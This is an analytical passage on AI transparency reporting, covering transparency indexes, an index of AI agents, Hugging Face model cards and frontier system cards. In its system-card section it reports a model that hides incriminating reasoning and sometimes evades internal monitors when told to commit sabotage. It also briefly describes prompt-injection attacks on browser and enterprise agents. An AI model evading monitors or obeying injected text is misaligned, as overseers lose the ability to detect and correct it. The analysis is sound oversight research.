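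Companies can also earn points by explaining what they don't know. A company that sells its model to other businesses may not see how their customers use it, and if it says so, the scorers accept that as an answer to some questions. Writer got full marks for usage data, although no company in the index published detailed figures on how much people use its model. Giving credit for these explanations is sensible, but it means a company can get a perfect score on a subject while disclosing very few facts about it.

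### Objections to the scoring

Each item scores one point or zero, so the scores don't show partial disclosure. Anthropic complained that it got no credit for disclosing what kinds of input and output Claude handles, because the same item also asks for the model's size and design. It wanted the team to split the item. On another item, it named several outside bodies that had tested Claude before release, including the American and British government institutes, but scored zero because it hadn't disclosed the terms on which they worked. Those terms matter because a tester who needs the company's permission to publish is less independent, but a company that named no testers would also have scored zero.

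The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies as much credit for being clear about a missing protection as for having one. Anthropic received a point on the detection of AI-generated content for acknowledging that it doesn't watermark Claude's text. It received another for its policy on legal action against researchers, which protects people who report ordinary security flaws but excludes those who test the model's behaviour. This scoring encourages candour, but it will mislead readers who take the total for a safety rating.

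The scorers treated rankings inconsistently. They gave Anthropic the point for listing its own products, though they noted that it hadn't ranked them, but refused the point for outside products partly because those weren't ranked. Anthropic also questioned whether some items, such as the number of customers with early access, are relevant to responsible development. That objection has some merit if the aim is safety, but less if the aim is to inform customers and competitors about the market.

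### Refusals, ties and later editions

Joining the index is voluntary, and fewer companies now take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024. Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia and 01.AI declined, and Stability AI and Zhipu AI didn't reply. One company said it was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. A third said such transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest-scoring companies do sell to businesses.

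These nine companies received no score, so refusing did them little harm. The team scored another six that hadn't agreed to report, and four of them ended up at the bottom. Refusal is therefore safe only for a company that the team is willing to leave out. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had scores between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little benefit in a high one. They found no evidence that the members coordinate their answers.

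The researchers have ties to several of the companies. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, though according to the paper, the team had finished scoring by then and a colleague reviewed his work. Sayash Kapoor used to work at Meta, Shayne Longpre interned at Google twice, and Percy Liang consulted for Microsoft until 2023 and co-founded Together AI. Stanford's centre also has partnerships with Google and IBM. Google's score of 41 doesn't look like favouritism. The IBM partnership deserves the most attention because IBM scored 95, but the team publishes IBM's answers next to the scores and the reasons for them, so readers can check every point.

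In July 2026 the index's website still showed the December 2025 edition, which covers the companies' main models as of May 2025. The results can look newer than they are because Wan and colleagues published them in a journal in 2026. They expect the next edition to find more disclosure about training data, because EU law now requires a public summary of it. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a narrower study by Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, which reviewed more than 150 documents to see how well thirteen providers report the effects of their models after release, including usage and incidents.

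## Empty safety fields in the 2025 AI Agent Index

Many customers now use foundation models through agents that browse the web, edit files or update a sales database. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues) records what the makers of thirty such products disclose. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 agents in less depth. It had already found plenty of information about what agents can do but much less about their safety.

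The team began with 95 candidates. To qualify, a product had to be open to the public, need little setup, handle general tasks and be able to use software tools at least three times on its own. It also had to be prominent, for instance because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. Of the 30 products in the index, 12 are chat assistants with tools, 5 mainly operate a web browser, phone or computer, and 13 are enterprise platforms on which businesses build agents to automate their own work.

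Each agent has 45 fields, for a total of 1,350 cells. Seven of the researchers, not the companies, filled them in using only public information such as documentation, websites and demonstrations. They ran no tests of their own. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They settled discrepancies in only 37 cells.

On 12 December 2025 the team sent the companies their draft entries and gave them four weeks to correct them. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports that 23% had replied by publication, with substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 entries. Companies' replies filled some of the blanks in Stanford's index, but few companies replied here, perhaps partly because the four weeks included Christmas. Some blanks probably cover information that a company would have provided if pressed, so a blank in this index is weaker evidence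 of reluctance to disclose than one in Stanford's.

### Three codes for missing information

The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, "None" when they had confirmed that something doesn't exist, and "Not applicable" when the question didn't fit the agent. Anthropic has no parent company, for example, so that field is "Not applicable" for its agents, and counting it as blank would wrongly treat it as undisclosed information.

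The difference between "None" and "None found" matters most for safety. One field covers sandboxing, running an agent in a closed-off environment to limit the damage it can do. A customer who reads "None" knows the agent is not sandboxed and can put it on a separate computer. If the entry is "None found", the customer has to ask the company, because the agent may be well contained or not contained at all.

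These codes record what the researchers know, not why a company disclosed nothing. "None found" could mean that the company never ran a test, ran it and kept the result private, or published it somewhere the researchers didn't look. Only the company can say which is true. A typed omission, which is a blank that must include a stated reason, would require the company to explain.

Some entries combine a code with other evidence. In the AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry, which covers a tool for automating web tasks, the field for whether the tool identifies itself to websites reads "None found", then quotes the company's boast that its infrastructure is "stealth by default". That is fairly good evidence that the tool doesn't identify itself, so "None" might be the better code. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry has "None found specific to ChatGPT Agent, likely similar to ChatGPT" for conduct on the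 web. Anyone counting blanks has to decide whether to include cells like these.

### Where the blanks fall

The 2025 AI Agent Index found no public information for 227 of its 1,350 cells (17%). Eight of its 45 fields concern safety: guardrails (built-in limits on harmful actions), sandboxing, the risks evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark performance, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) and known incidents. In those eight fields, 135 of 240 cells are blank (56%), compared with 92 of 1,110 (8%) in the other 37.

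Two of the eight fields are poor measures of safety disclosure. The benchmark field covers what an agent can do, and only nine agents have results there. The incident field covers security failures and reported concerns. The researchers found these for only eight agents, and a blank may mean there were none to find. If every other agent counts as blank in these two fields, they account for 43 of the 135 blanks. Without them, 92 of the remaining 180 cells would be blank, still just over half.

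| Type of agent | Agents | Safety cells | Blank | Share blank | Share reported in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 104 | 69 | 66% | 63% |
| Browser | 5 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 64% |
| Chat | 12 | 96 | 42 | 44% | 43% |

The last column comes from the University of Cambridge's press page, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. That page gives a total of 198 blank cells, while the AI Agent Index home page gives 227, and neither explains the difference. The press page lists five agents with known incidents, and the paper lists eight. Three more incident entries should have reduced the number of blanks, but it rose by 29, so the team must have recoded other cells or changed its counting rule. Mixed entries such as Browser Use's may be part of the reason.

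The earlier percentages don't quite fit the design either. Five browser agents with eight fields each make 40 cells, and 64% of that is 25.6 cells. The team may have left out cells marked "Not applicable". The figures in the paper add up, so they are the better ones to use, but the order of browser and enterprise agents means little because it reversed between the two counts and a single cell changes the browser figure by 2.5 points.

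Chat agents did better in both counts, probably because seven of the twelve come from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which already publish safety reports on their models. But the two agents with the least safety information, from Moonshot AI and Manus, are also chat agents, and each has an entry in only one of the eight fields.

### Certificates, frameworks and test results

| Information | Agents that have it (of 30) |
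|---|---|
| Compliance with an assurance standard | 25 |
| Bug bounty or other programme for reporting flaws | 18 |
| AI safety framework | 15 |
| Capability benchmark results | 9 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |

Only five agents have no documented compliance standard. The most familiar standards are SOC 2, under which an outside auditor reports on how a company protects data, and ISO 27001, which covers information security management internationally. Meeting them takes work. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, has a 2025 SOC 2 report that covers its controls over a full year. Companies presumably do this work because business customers ask for it. Most makers of agents will therefore pay for an outside check when a sale depends on it, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for the blanks further down the table. But an audit of data protection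 doesn't measure how often an agent obeys instructions planted on a malicious web page.

A safety framework is a company's general policy for managing AI risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Fifteen agents have one, ten have none documented, and the paper doesn't account for the other five. These counts are per agent, but a company can write one framework for all its agents. OpenAI, for example, could cover its five agents in the index with one framework, but it would need to test each agent separately, and probably again after a major update. This difference in labour may partly explain why fifteen agents have frameworks and five have internal safety results.

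The 2025 AI Agent Index has no information on third-party testing for 23 agents and lists documented tests for three. The other four fall in between, perhaps because their developers mention a test without describing it.

### HubSpot Breeze and Claude Code

HubSpot Breeze lets a business create agents by filling in templates. By default a person has to approve an agent's actions, but a business can set agents to run without approval, for example whenever a customer record changes. HubSpot names Packetlabs as the security firm that carried out a penetration test, in which hired specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, but Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot gives no method or results.

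HubSpot's *Trust Center* announces a summary of a 2025 penetration test that included the language models behind its AI features. According to the announcement, the summary covers the scope, methods, key findings and fixes. Non-customers must sign a confidentiality agreement to open restricted documents, and it's unclear from the announcement whether the summary is one of them. The test is already done and written up, so HubSpot could post the findings publicly in very little time.

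HubSpot's public material is much more general. Its *Breeze Agents* page describes fourteen agents and lists the same three security frameworks under each. An agent that writes social media posts gets the same list as one that emails potential customers, although their mistakes would do very different kinds of harm. Packetlabs' *HubSpot case study*, which is promotional, mentions hard-to-detect vulnerabilities without identifying any.

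Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a profile by a security vendor, however, says that Packetlabs found low overall risk but that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as a web page. The profile cites the index's own entry for Breeze, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that HubSpot gives no results. The profile also gives two different overall risk scores for Breeze, so the claim needs to be checked against the test report.

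Companies might reasonably keep quiet about a weakness that attackers could still use. Salesforce, whose Agentforce is also in the index, publishes a *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025) that expressly leaves out all findings. Ordinary software companies sometimes disclose more. *CDCK 2025 Security Assessment* (2025), published by the forum software company Discourse, names the tester and the dates, and reports one moderate and one low-risk issue. A second test confirmed that Discourse had fixed both, so the summary is of almost no use to attackers. If Breeze has an open prompt-injection problem, HubSpot can't yet publish a summary that reassuring, but it could still give the number and severity of the findings.

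Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is the only one of the thirty with information in all eight safety fields. Some of it is easy to check by installing the program and trying to make it break its rules. The agent starts with permission only to read files, asks before it edits them or runs commands, and can write only inside the folder where the user started it.

The entries on testing are thinner. The index uses the same sentence for the risks evaluated and for internal safety results, noting that the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the underlying model, has a section on agentic misuse. The entries for third-party testing and benchmarks also refer to that system card, so one document supplies half of the eight answers. The researchers' instructions say that tests of a model alone shouldn't normally count as tests of an agent. The researchers presumably accepted these tests because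 they cover the model's use of tools. The paper says in most places that four agents, including Claude Code, have their own system cards, but its case study of ChatGPT Agent says only two do.

The 2025 AI Agent Index lists a cyber-espionage campaign under known incidents for Claude Code. If the researchers counted this field as blank for agents with no known incidents, an agent could fill all eight fields only if it had a known incident.

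Claude Code's eight filled fields give its users more to check, though they don't mean it is safe or even fully documented. Readers of its entry can open a published report and look for the results, but from the Breeze entry they learn only that a test took place.

### Reasons to be careful with a blank

HubSpot's test shows that a company may have tested an agent without publishing the results, so the 25 agents that disclose no internal safety results are not necessarily untested. The same caution applies to the five agents from Chinese companies, only one of which has a published safety framework. Two native Chinese speakers checked for documents in Mandarin, but the 2025 AI Agent Index acknowledges that a company may follow a standard without saying so publicly.

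Documents about the underlying model may also cover some of an agent's risks. Most of the thirty agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If OpenAI has tested whether a GPT model refuses to help make a weapon, a company that builds on the model has some reason to rely on the result, though its own instructions and tools could change the behaviour. Other dangers come from the agent itself. In 2025 security researchers found that text on a malicious web page could make Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, carry out commands. Other attacks took data from services that users had connected to Comet. The harm from such an attack depends on which accounts the browser can reach and which actions it takes without asking, which a report on the model alone can't cover. Perplexity has published research on defences against prompt injection, but the index team found no safety results for Comet.

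Another excuse for enterprise platforms is that they may not have the information. HubSpot doesn't know every task its customers will set, and the customers can't inspect the model. A failure rate from one business may mean little for another with different tools and permissions. This is a good reason not to publish a single failure rate for everything customers might build, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing about the fourteen agents HubSpot designed itself, which it could test with their standard settings.

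### The charge of safety-washing

Staufer and colleagues suggest that the pattern is "a weaker form of 'safety-washing'", in which companies publish reassuring general frameworks but only selected evidence about the risks. The counts support the first half of that claim, since fifteen agents have frameworks and only five have internal safety results, which leaves at least ten with a framework but no published results. Even among the thirteen agents that the team puts at the highest levels of autonomy, there are published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four.

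The researchers also argue that developers are much more open about what their agents can do than about safety. This is true of product descriptions but less true of test results, since nine agents have published capability benchmarks and five have published internal safety results. The gap was much wider among the developers in Stanford's index. Most agent developers publish neither kind of result, which could be explained by a shortage of good tests at least as well as by an attempt to hide bad news.

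The claim that companies select their evidence is harder to support, because it implies that they have results they chose not to release. Salesforce does, and HubSpot may, but both cases concern security flaws, which companies have an ordinary reason to keep private. For most of the other empty fields, public documents can't show whether any results exist. To establish that companies hide bad results, someone would have to obtain the unpublished tests, for instance through a regulator or a lawsuit, and compare them with the published ones.

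## Model cards on Hugging Face and the effect of automatic filling

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish AI models for others to download. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza et al.) counted 456,545 ready-to-use models there in June 2024, about 88% of them uploaded by individuals. Individuals have few trade secrets to protect and probably no lawyer reviewing what they publish, so the site is a good place to see what people leave out of documentation when the main obstacle is the work of writing it.

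A model's card is a text file that Hugging Face displays as the model's front page. The site's template follows the card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, with sections including training, evaluation, uses, limitations and environmental impact. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the work among a team. A "sociotechnic", someone who studies how technology affects people, has to write about bias and risks, and a project organiser about the model's uses. A person working alone has to do all of it, but can skip any section.

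In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Madaio and Li (2025) interviewed 17 developers who document models on platforms like Hugging Face. The developers were unsure what to write, how to test their models, and who should document a model that passes through several hands. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a census of Hugging Face, found cards for only 67% of models, and half of those cards had about 238 words or fewer.

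### What 32,111 cards contained

The best baseline is from October 2022, when Hugging Face had 74,970 models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found cards for 32,111 of them, or 43%, though these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They then searched each card's headings and text for keywords to see which sections it contained.

| Section | All cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
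|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These figures don't fit the claim that people fill in vague fields and skip specific ones. Training sections are full of specifics, such as the learning rate (how far each step of training adjusts the model) and the number of passes through the data. More than four in five cards have no limitations section, even though an author could write a vague one, such as "This model may be biased", in ten seconds without committing to anything.

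The usual complaint about boilerplate fits the most popular models better. Among cards with a limitations section, 11.6% contain a disclaimer, for example that anyone who builds on the model is responsible for reducing its risks. Among the top 100, 89.2% do. Legal exposure may explain the difference, since a disclaimer could help a defendant in court. But the popular cards are also more likely to name actual weaknesses in the data or the model, so boilerplate isn't simply replacing information.

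### How much of this did software write?

Some of the specifics take their authors no effort, because Trainer, a program for training models, produces a card when it finishes. In the card for a model that its owner called *no_need_to_name_this*, Trainer filled in the training settings and put "More information needed" under the description, the intended uses and limitations, and the data. A comment at the top suggests that the owner should proofread and complete the card, then delete the comment, but the owner left the card incomplete and the comment in place.

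Liang and colleagues found that 542 of the 639 completed environmental impact sections contained standard text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card. Excluding those sections, only 97 of the 32,111 cards, or 0.3%, had the section.

Nobody has published an equivalent figure for training sections. About 39.5% of the completed ones, or roughly 9,400 cards, discuss settings, but people typed some of these in by hand. Liang and colleagues give "The following hyperparameters were used during training" as a typical sentence, and Trainer inserts exactly that sentence. So software certainly wrote some of these sections and may have written thousands.

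The trend over time also suggests that software is filling in some sections. After adjusting for the type of model, the share of cards with a training section was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week, and the share with an environmental section was rising slightly. The shares for all other sections were falling, with limitations down almost 0.3 points a week. Growing use of tools that fill in only the training and environmental sections would produce this pattern, although an influx of less careful users could also have contributed.

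The work of filling in fields therefore explains these cards better than a preference for vagueness does. Cards contained specific answers when software filled them in automatically, but most lacked even a vague answer where a person had to write one.

However, an outsider can't always test a specific answer. To check the settings in the *no_need_to_name_this* card, somebody would have to repeat the training, but the card describes the training data as "an unknown dataset". Another Trainer card, *test_trainer*, reports a loss (a measure of error) of 0.0033 on "the None dataset". Nobody can reproduce that figure or tell what it measures, although it looks like a very good test result.

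### An experiment with 42 cards

If labour is the obstacle, it matters how much work a good card takes and what its author gains. Liang and colleagues tested this on popular models from 2021 and 2022 that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards for 42 of them in November 2022. The cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each.

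The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. The effect of a card is the difference between the two changes:

effect = change with a new card − change without one

For the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2% with new cards and 2.4% without, so the cards had no visible effect. For the second batch of 16, uploaded a week later, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

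Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden the effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and affected the comparison models too. The cards may help, but an author can't count on it, because with so few models, one or two that happened to become popular could account for much of the 29%.

The experiment also can't show which part of a card attracts users. Instructions for running the model seem a more likely reason to download it than a list of its biases. Describing a model from existing information takes 40 minutes, but testing it for bias would take far longer, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much work the fields that matter most for safety require.

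### Why later counts disagree

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90%. Three years earlier, the figure for evaluation was 15.4%, but most of this difference probably comes from how the cards were chosen and how evaluation was counted.

The 100 cards cover a deliberately wide range of models, whereas the 32,111 include every abandoned experiment on the site that had a card. Popularity alone makes a large difference, since 47% of the top 100 models already had an evaluation section in 2022. Mamirov and colleagues also gave credit for any mention of metrics, however superficial, and recorded separately whether it was detailed. They found 52 different headings for evaluation, some of which a keyword search could easily miss. Liang and colleagues removed all tables, where most people put test scores,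 before their own search. They also treated "Training Results" sections as part of training, though these may contain test scores too.

A general improvement since 2022 is a weaker explanation, because Chakraborti and colleagues found evaluations for only 15.9% of models in June 2024. However, they also counted models without cards.

Counts of safety information differ just as much. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download). All but two had a card, and 75.2% had safety-specific content.

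| Count | Models or cards covered | Evaluation | Limitations, risks or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 | 32,111 cards | 15.4% | 17.4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, 2024 | 456,545 models, some without cards | 15.9% | 2.2% |
| Mamirov and colleagues, 2025 | 100 varied cards | Over 90% | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues, 2026 | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | Not counted | 75.2% |

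The 2.2% is low partly because Chakraborti and colleagues excluded placeholder text. When someone uploads a model, Hugging Face's software can create a default card with "[More Information Needed]" under many headings. It can also insert a complete sentence saying that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model". A program that searches for the word "risks" will count that sentence as risk documentation. After removing such text, the team found that risk documentation was much rarer than earlier research had suggested.

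The 75.2% figure has the opposite weakness, because it depends on safety-related keywords. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections say only that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test or a failure. They found no relationship between a model's downloads and the depth of its safety documentation. Cards from the same developer did resemble each other, so a company's habits seem to matter more here than its audience.

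Only 21.2% of the 500 models had an acceptable use policy, a list of things users must not do with the model. This is surprising, because the field is easy to fill and all thirteen companies in Stanford's index publish terms of use. One reason may be that many of these models come with a standard open-source licence that allows any use, which a list of forbidden uses would contradict. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it in their cards, and Chae and colleagues counted those models as having none.

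### Testing, risk and the leaderboard

Developers who test their models might learn about the risks and write them down. Among 7,092 models with public training data and known size, Chakraborti and colleagues found that those with an evaluation were more likely to have risk documentation, even after adjusting for team size, popularity and other differences. They describe these models as "149.2% more likely" to have it, but the figure refers to odds. If a model without an evaluation had a 6% chance of having risk documentation, a similar model with one would have about a 14% chance.

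Testing and risk documentation probably go together because conscientious people complete more of the card, not because testing leads people to write about risks. Models that reported carbon emissions had almost nine times the odds of documenting risks, even though measuring electricity use doesn't teach people about bias. Medical and financial models, where mistakes can do serious harm, were no more likely than others to have risk documentation.

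The researchers then looked at 789 language models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Models with accuracy one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between models, had 53.4% lower odds of documenting risks. For a model with the group's average chance of 8.7%, that would correspond to a drop to about 4%. Only about 69 of the 789 models documented risks, so the estimate is based on few cases.

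Everyone on the leaderboard had submitted a model to a public test where other users watched for cheating, so a general fear of being checked can't explain the missing risk sections. Chakraborti and colleagues blame the incentive to compete on performance. A higher rank brings attention, but an honest account of a model's biases doesn't, and it might put users off. AI companies may have similar reasons for publishing ability scores more often than risk results.

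### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. It records the model's name, licence and datasets, along with documentation such as known limitations. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an existing program to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads.

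| Field | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Format, version and serial number of the list | 100% |
| Description | 99.99% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |

Almost every model has a description, but only 211 of the descriptions say anything useful.

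The program also gives each list a completeness score out of 100, and the average was 54. Twenty points are for required fields, such as the list's own serial number, which the program supplies itself. Up to 30 are for model-card documentation, including limitations and safety. A model with the lowest mark that Erfan and colleagues found in every category would still get almost half the points:

20 (required fields) + 8 (metadata) + 14.3 (identity and licence) + 1.8 (model card) + 5 (links) = 49.1

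The program deducts 5% for missing important fields, which leaves 46.6, the lowest score in the study. So a model that earns 1.8 of 30 points for documentation scores only about eight points below average.

The program found no statement of intended use and no performance metric for any of the 97,940 models. This can't be right, since Liang and colleagues found both in many cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction method may affect which fields appear. Automation can therefore create false blanks as well as false answers, and a zero in such a count may only mean that the software missed the information.

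### Cards written by language models

Trainer can only copy facts it has on record, but a language model can write a plausible paragraph for any field. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tests two ways of using a language model to generate model cards, on 48 long, detailed cards for popular models.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was first asked to rearrange each card to fit the standard template without adding anything. It invented material most often under ethical considerations and intended users, in 15 cards each. It listed "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" for models whose cards named few of these groups or none. In ten cards it copied the template's instructions into the ethics section, and in one card it added broad claims about safety practices that the developer had never made. It invented material in the test results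 sections of only two cards.

The researchers then removed the cards and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones from each model's files, including the research paper if there was one. Gemini had to cite a source for every statement and write "Insufficient information" where it found none. Twenty-six of the 48 new cards had no errors, and the others had between one and three faulty sections each. However, language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, checked the cards.

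Most of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. A reader can catch these by following the citation, so they are less troublesome than an invented ethics policy.

Twenty-six of the models had a research paper, and Toma and colleagues regenerated those cards without the paper. The software still described the intended uses of all 26 models and gave training details for 25, but it had no test results for 23 and nothing on ethical considerations for 18. It was allowed to answer "Insufficient information" and mostly did so when it lacked the information, which is better than boilerplate. Like "None found" in the AI Agent Index, though, that answer doesn't show whether the developer ran a test.

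A newer language model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still have few test results to report. The template asks for results for combinations of groups, such as darker-skinned women. These were missing from 44 of the 48 original cards, and 41 of the generated cards left the field blank. The field makes little sense for some of the documented models, such as one that forecasts time series. For the rest, somebody would have to run the test before software could report the result.

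## Safety reports published with the leading AI models

The companies that build the leading AI models run safety tests and publish long reports on them. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 system and model cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards average 30,700 words each, or about two hours of reading. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed that model cards be one or two pages long.

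Legal caution probably explains some of the length. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on one of OpenAI's cards, says that much of the material has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks just as a reader would expect, and skips it. Grossman predicted something similar of sellers who fear lawsuits, although a thorough company with no such fear would also report many unsurprising results.

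Even someone who read every report would find the models hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that some companies report dozens of tests and others only a handful. Companies that use the same test may give their models different tools or different amounts of time to reason. xAI published no extensive card for any Grok model before Grok 4.6 in August 2026. Companies also replace tests once their models score near the maximum, which is sensible but prevents comparison with earlier models on those tests.

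Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the website that came out of this project, reduces 28 of these reports to trading cards. The 28,000-word report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra becomes a rating of 99, a few test scores and a short description. The cards are far easier to compare than the reports, but they can't correct for differences in how the companies ran their tests.

### Half as many flags

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly meaning it is more likely to respect limits and do only what people have authorised. Part of the evidence is a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its programming agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is a specific result from a large test, but nobody outside the company can rerun it because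 the tasks are internal.

OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor. The model has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and is less likely to put anything incriminating there. When testers told it to commit certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. If the monitors flag fewer incidents, the model could therefore be misbehaving less, or the monitors could be missing more.

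Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 incidents. Astra would then have 40 flags, which could mean 50 incidents if the monitor still caught 80% of them, or 80 incidents if it caught only half. OpenAI points out that the evasion occurred mostly in tests where people instructed the model to evade, and that Astra was less likely to break security restrictions in other tests. Some of the improvement is probably real, but readers would need the monitor's detection rate for each model to estimate how much.

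Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised the alignment section. It explained which tests it had built after training the model, which matters because a model can learn to pass the tests it trains on. It added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the test. A wrong score can be found and replaced, but it is much less clear what finding would oblige OpenAI to withdraw the claim that Astra is better aligned.

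### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It sets out what a report should contain so that outsiders can judge the quality of a test. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: how relevant the test is to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's full ability, how the model performed, how people or other models performed, and what the developer concluded.

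Developers can use the criteria as a checklist while they write, and outsiders can use them to grade a finished report. McCaslin and colleagues also wrote sample answers they would consider exemplary. These should help with vague answers, since a developer can't easily claim to have misunderstood a question that comes with one. Stanford's index also supplies sample answers.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison measures what they chose to report without a template, and a missing item does not mean a company refused to disclose it.

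The same paper mentions that several developers already share many details of their tests with chosen outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. Those developers have the information and have already done much of the work of writing it up. If they leave those details out of their public reports, the likelier reasons are the danger of publishing them, competition, legal exposure or fear of a wider audience checking them.

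Meeting STREAM's criteria doesn't establish that a figure is right. A developer could satisfy the criterion on human performance with a badly chosen group of people, and a grader would need some knowledge of biology to notice. STREAM also covers one test at a time, so a report could describe five tests perfectly and leave out a sixth that went badly, much as Milgrom's salesman reports only his most favourable facts.

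### How outsiders tested GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. In the system card, OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical capability and Critical, a level above High, for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for tests of the High biological level, tests of the Critical level and "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore see which results OpenAI used for its ratings and which it included only for information.

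SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test in the kind of detail that STREAM calls for. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, gave the model difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. An early version scored about 61%, well above the human experts' score of 21.6%.

Which version of the model was tested matters as much as the score. Companies use separate programs called classifiers to block dangerous requests, and they also train the models themselves to refuse. A refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, so SecureBio tested one version without the biological classifiers and another, which OpenAI has not released, without any biological safeguards. It left refused questions out of the 61%, so the figure measures what the model knows rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

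SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered a final report on 13 November. OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods. A high score after four days is good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score might only mean that the testers needed more time.

The most important finding came from a SecureBio test that asks an AI agent to get past the checks that companies making DNA to order use to catch dangerous requests. With the classifiers off, earlier models had refused every time, but the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all.

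An ordinary customer could not easily have found this weakness. In the versions with all their safeguards, the classifiers blocked every request, so the gap showed only when OpenAI switched them off for a tester. For a closed model, a proper test of dangerous abilities depends on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing a test whose unflattering result became public. It had also fixed the problem before release, which made the result much less damaging to publish.

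### Tests without a threshold

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several newer tests. In one of them, Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model can't have read the answers during training. This makes the test more trustworthy, but it also means outsiders can't repeat it. The test is also small. If OpenAI marked each prediction simply right or wrong, one experiment would move the score by almost five percentage points.

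In another test, EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent methods for predicting things like how an enzyme behaves. OpenAI measures accuracy against results it has withheld from the model, and grades novelty separately. Someone with the same data could confirm the accuracy, but competent biologists might well disagree about the novelty.

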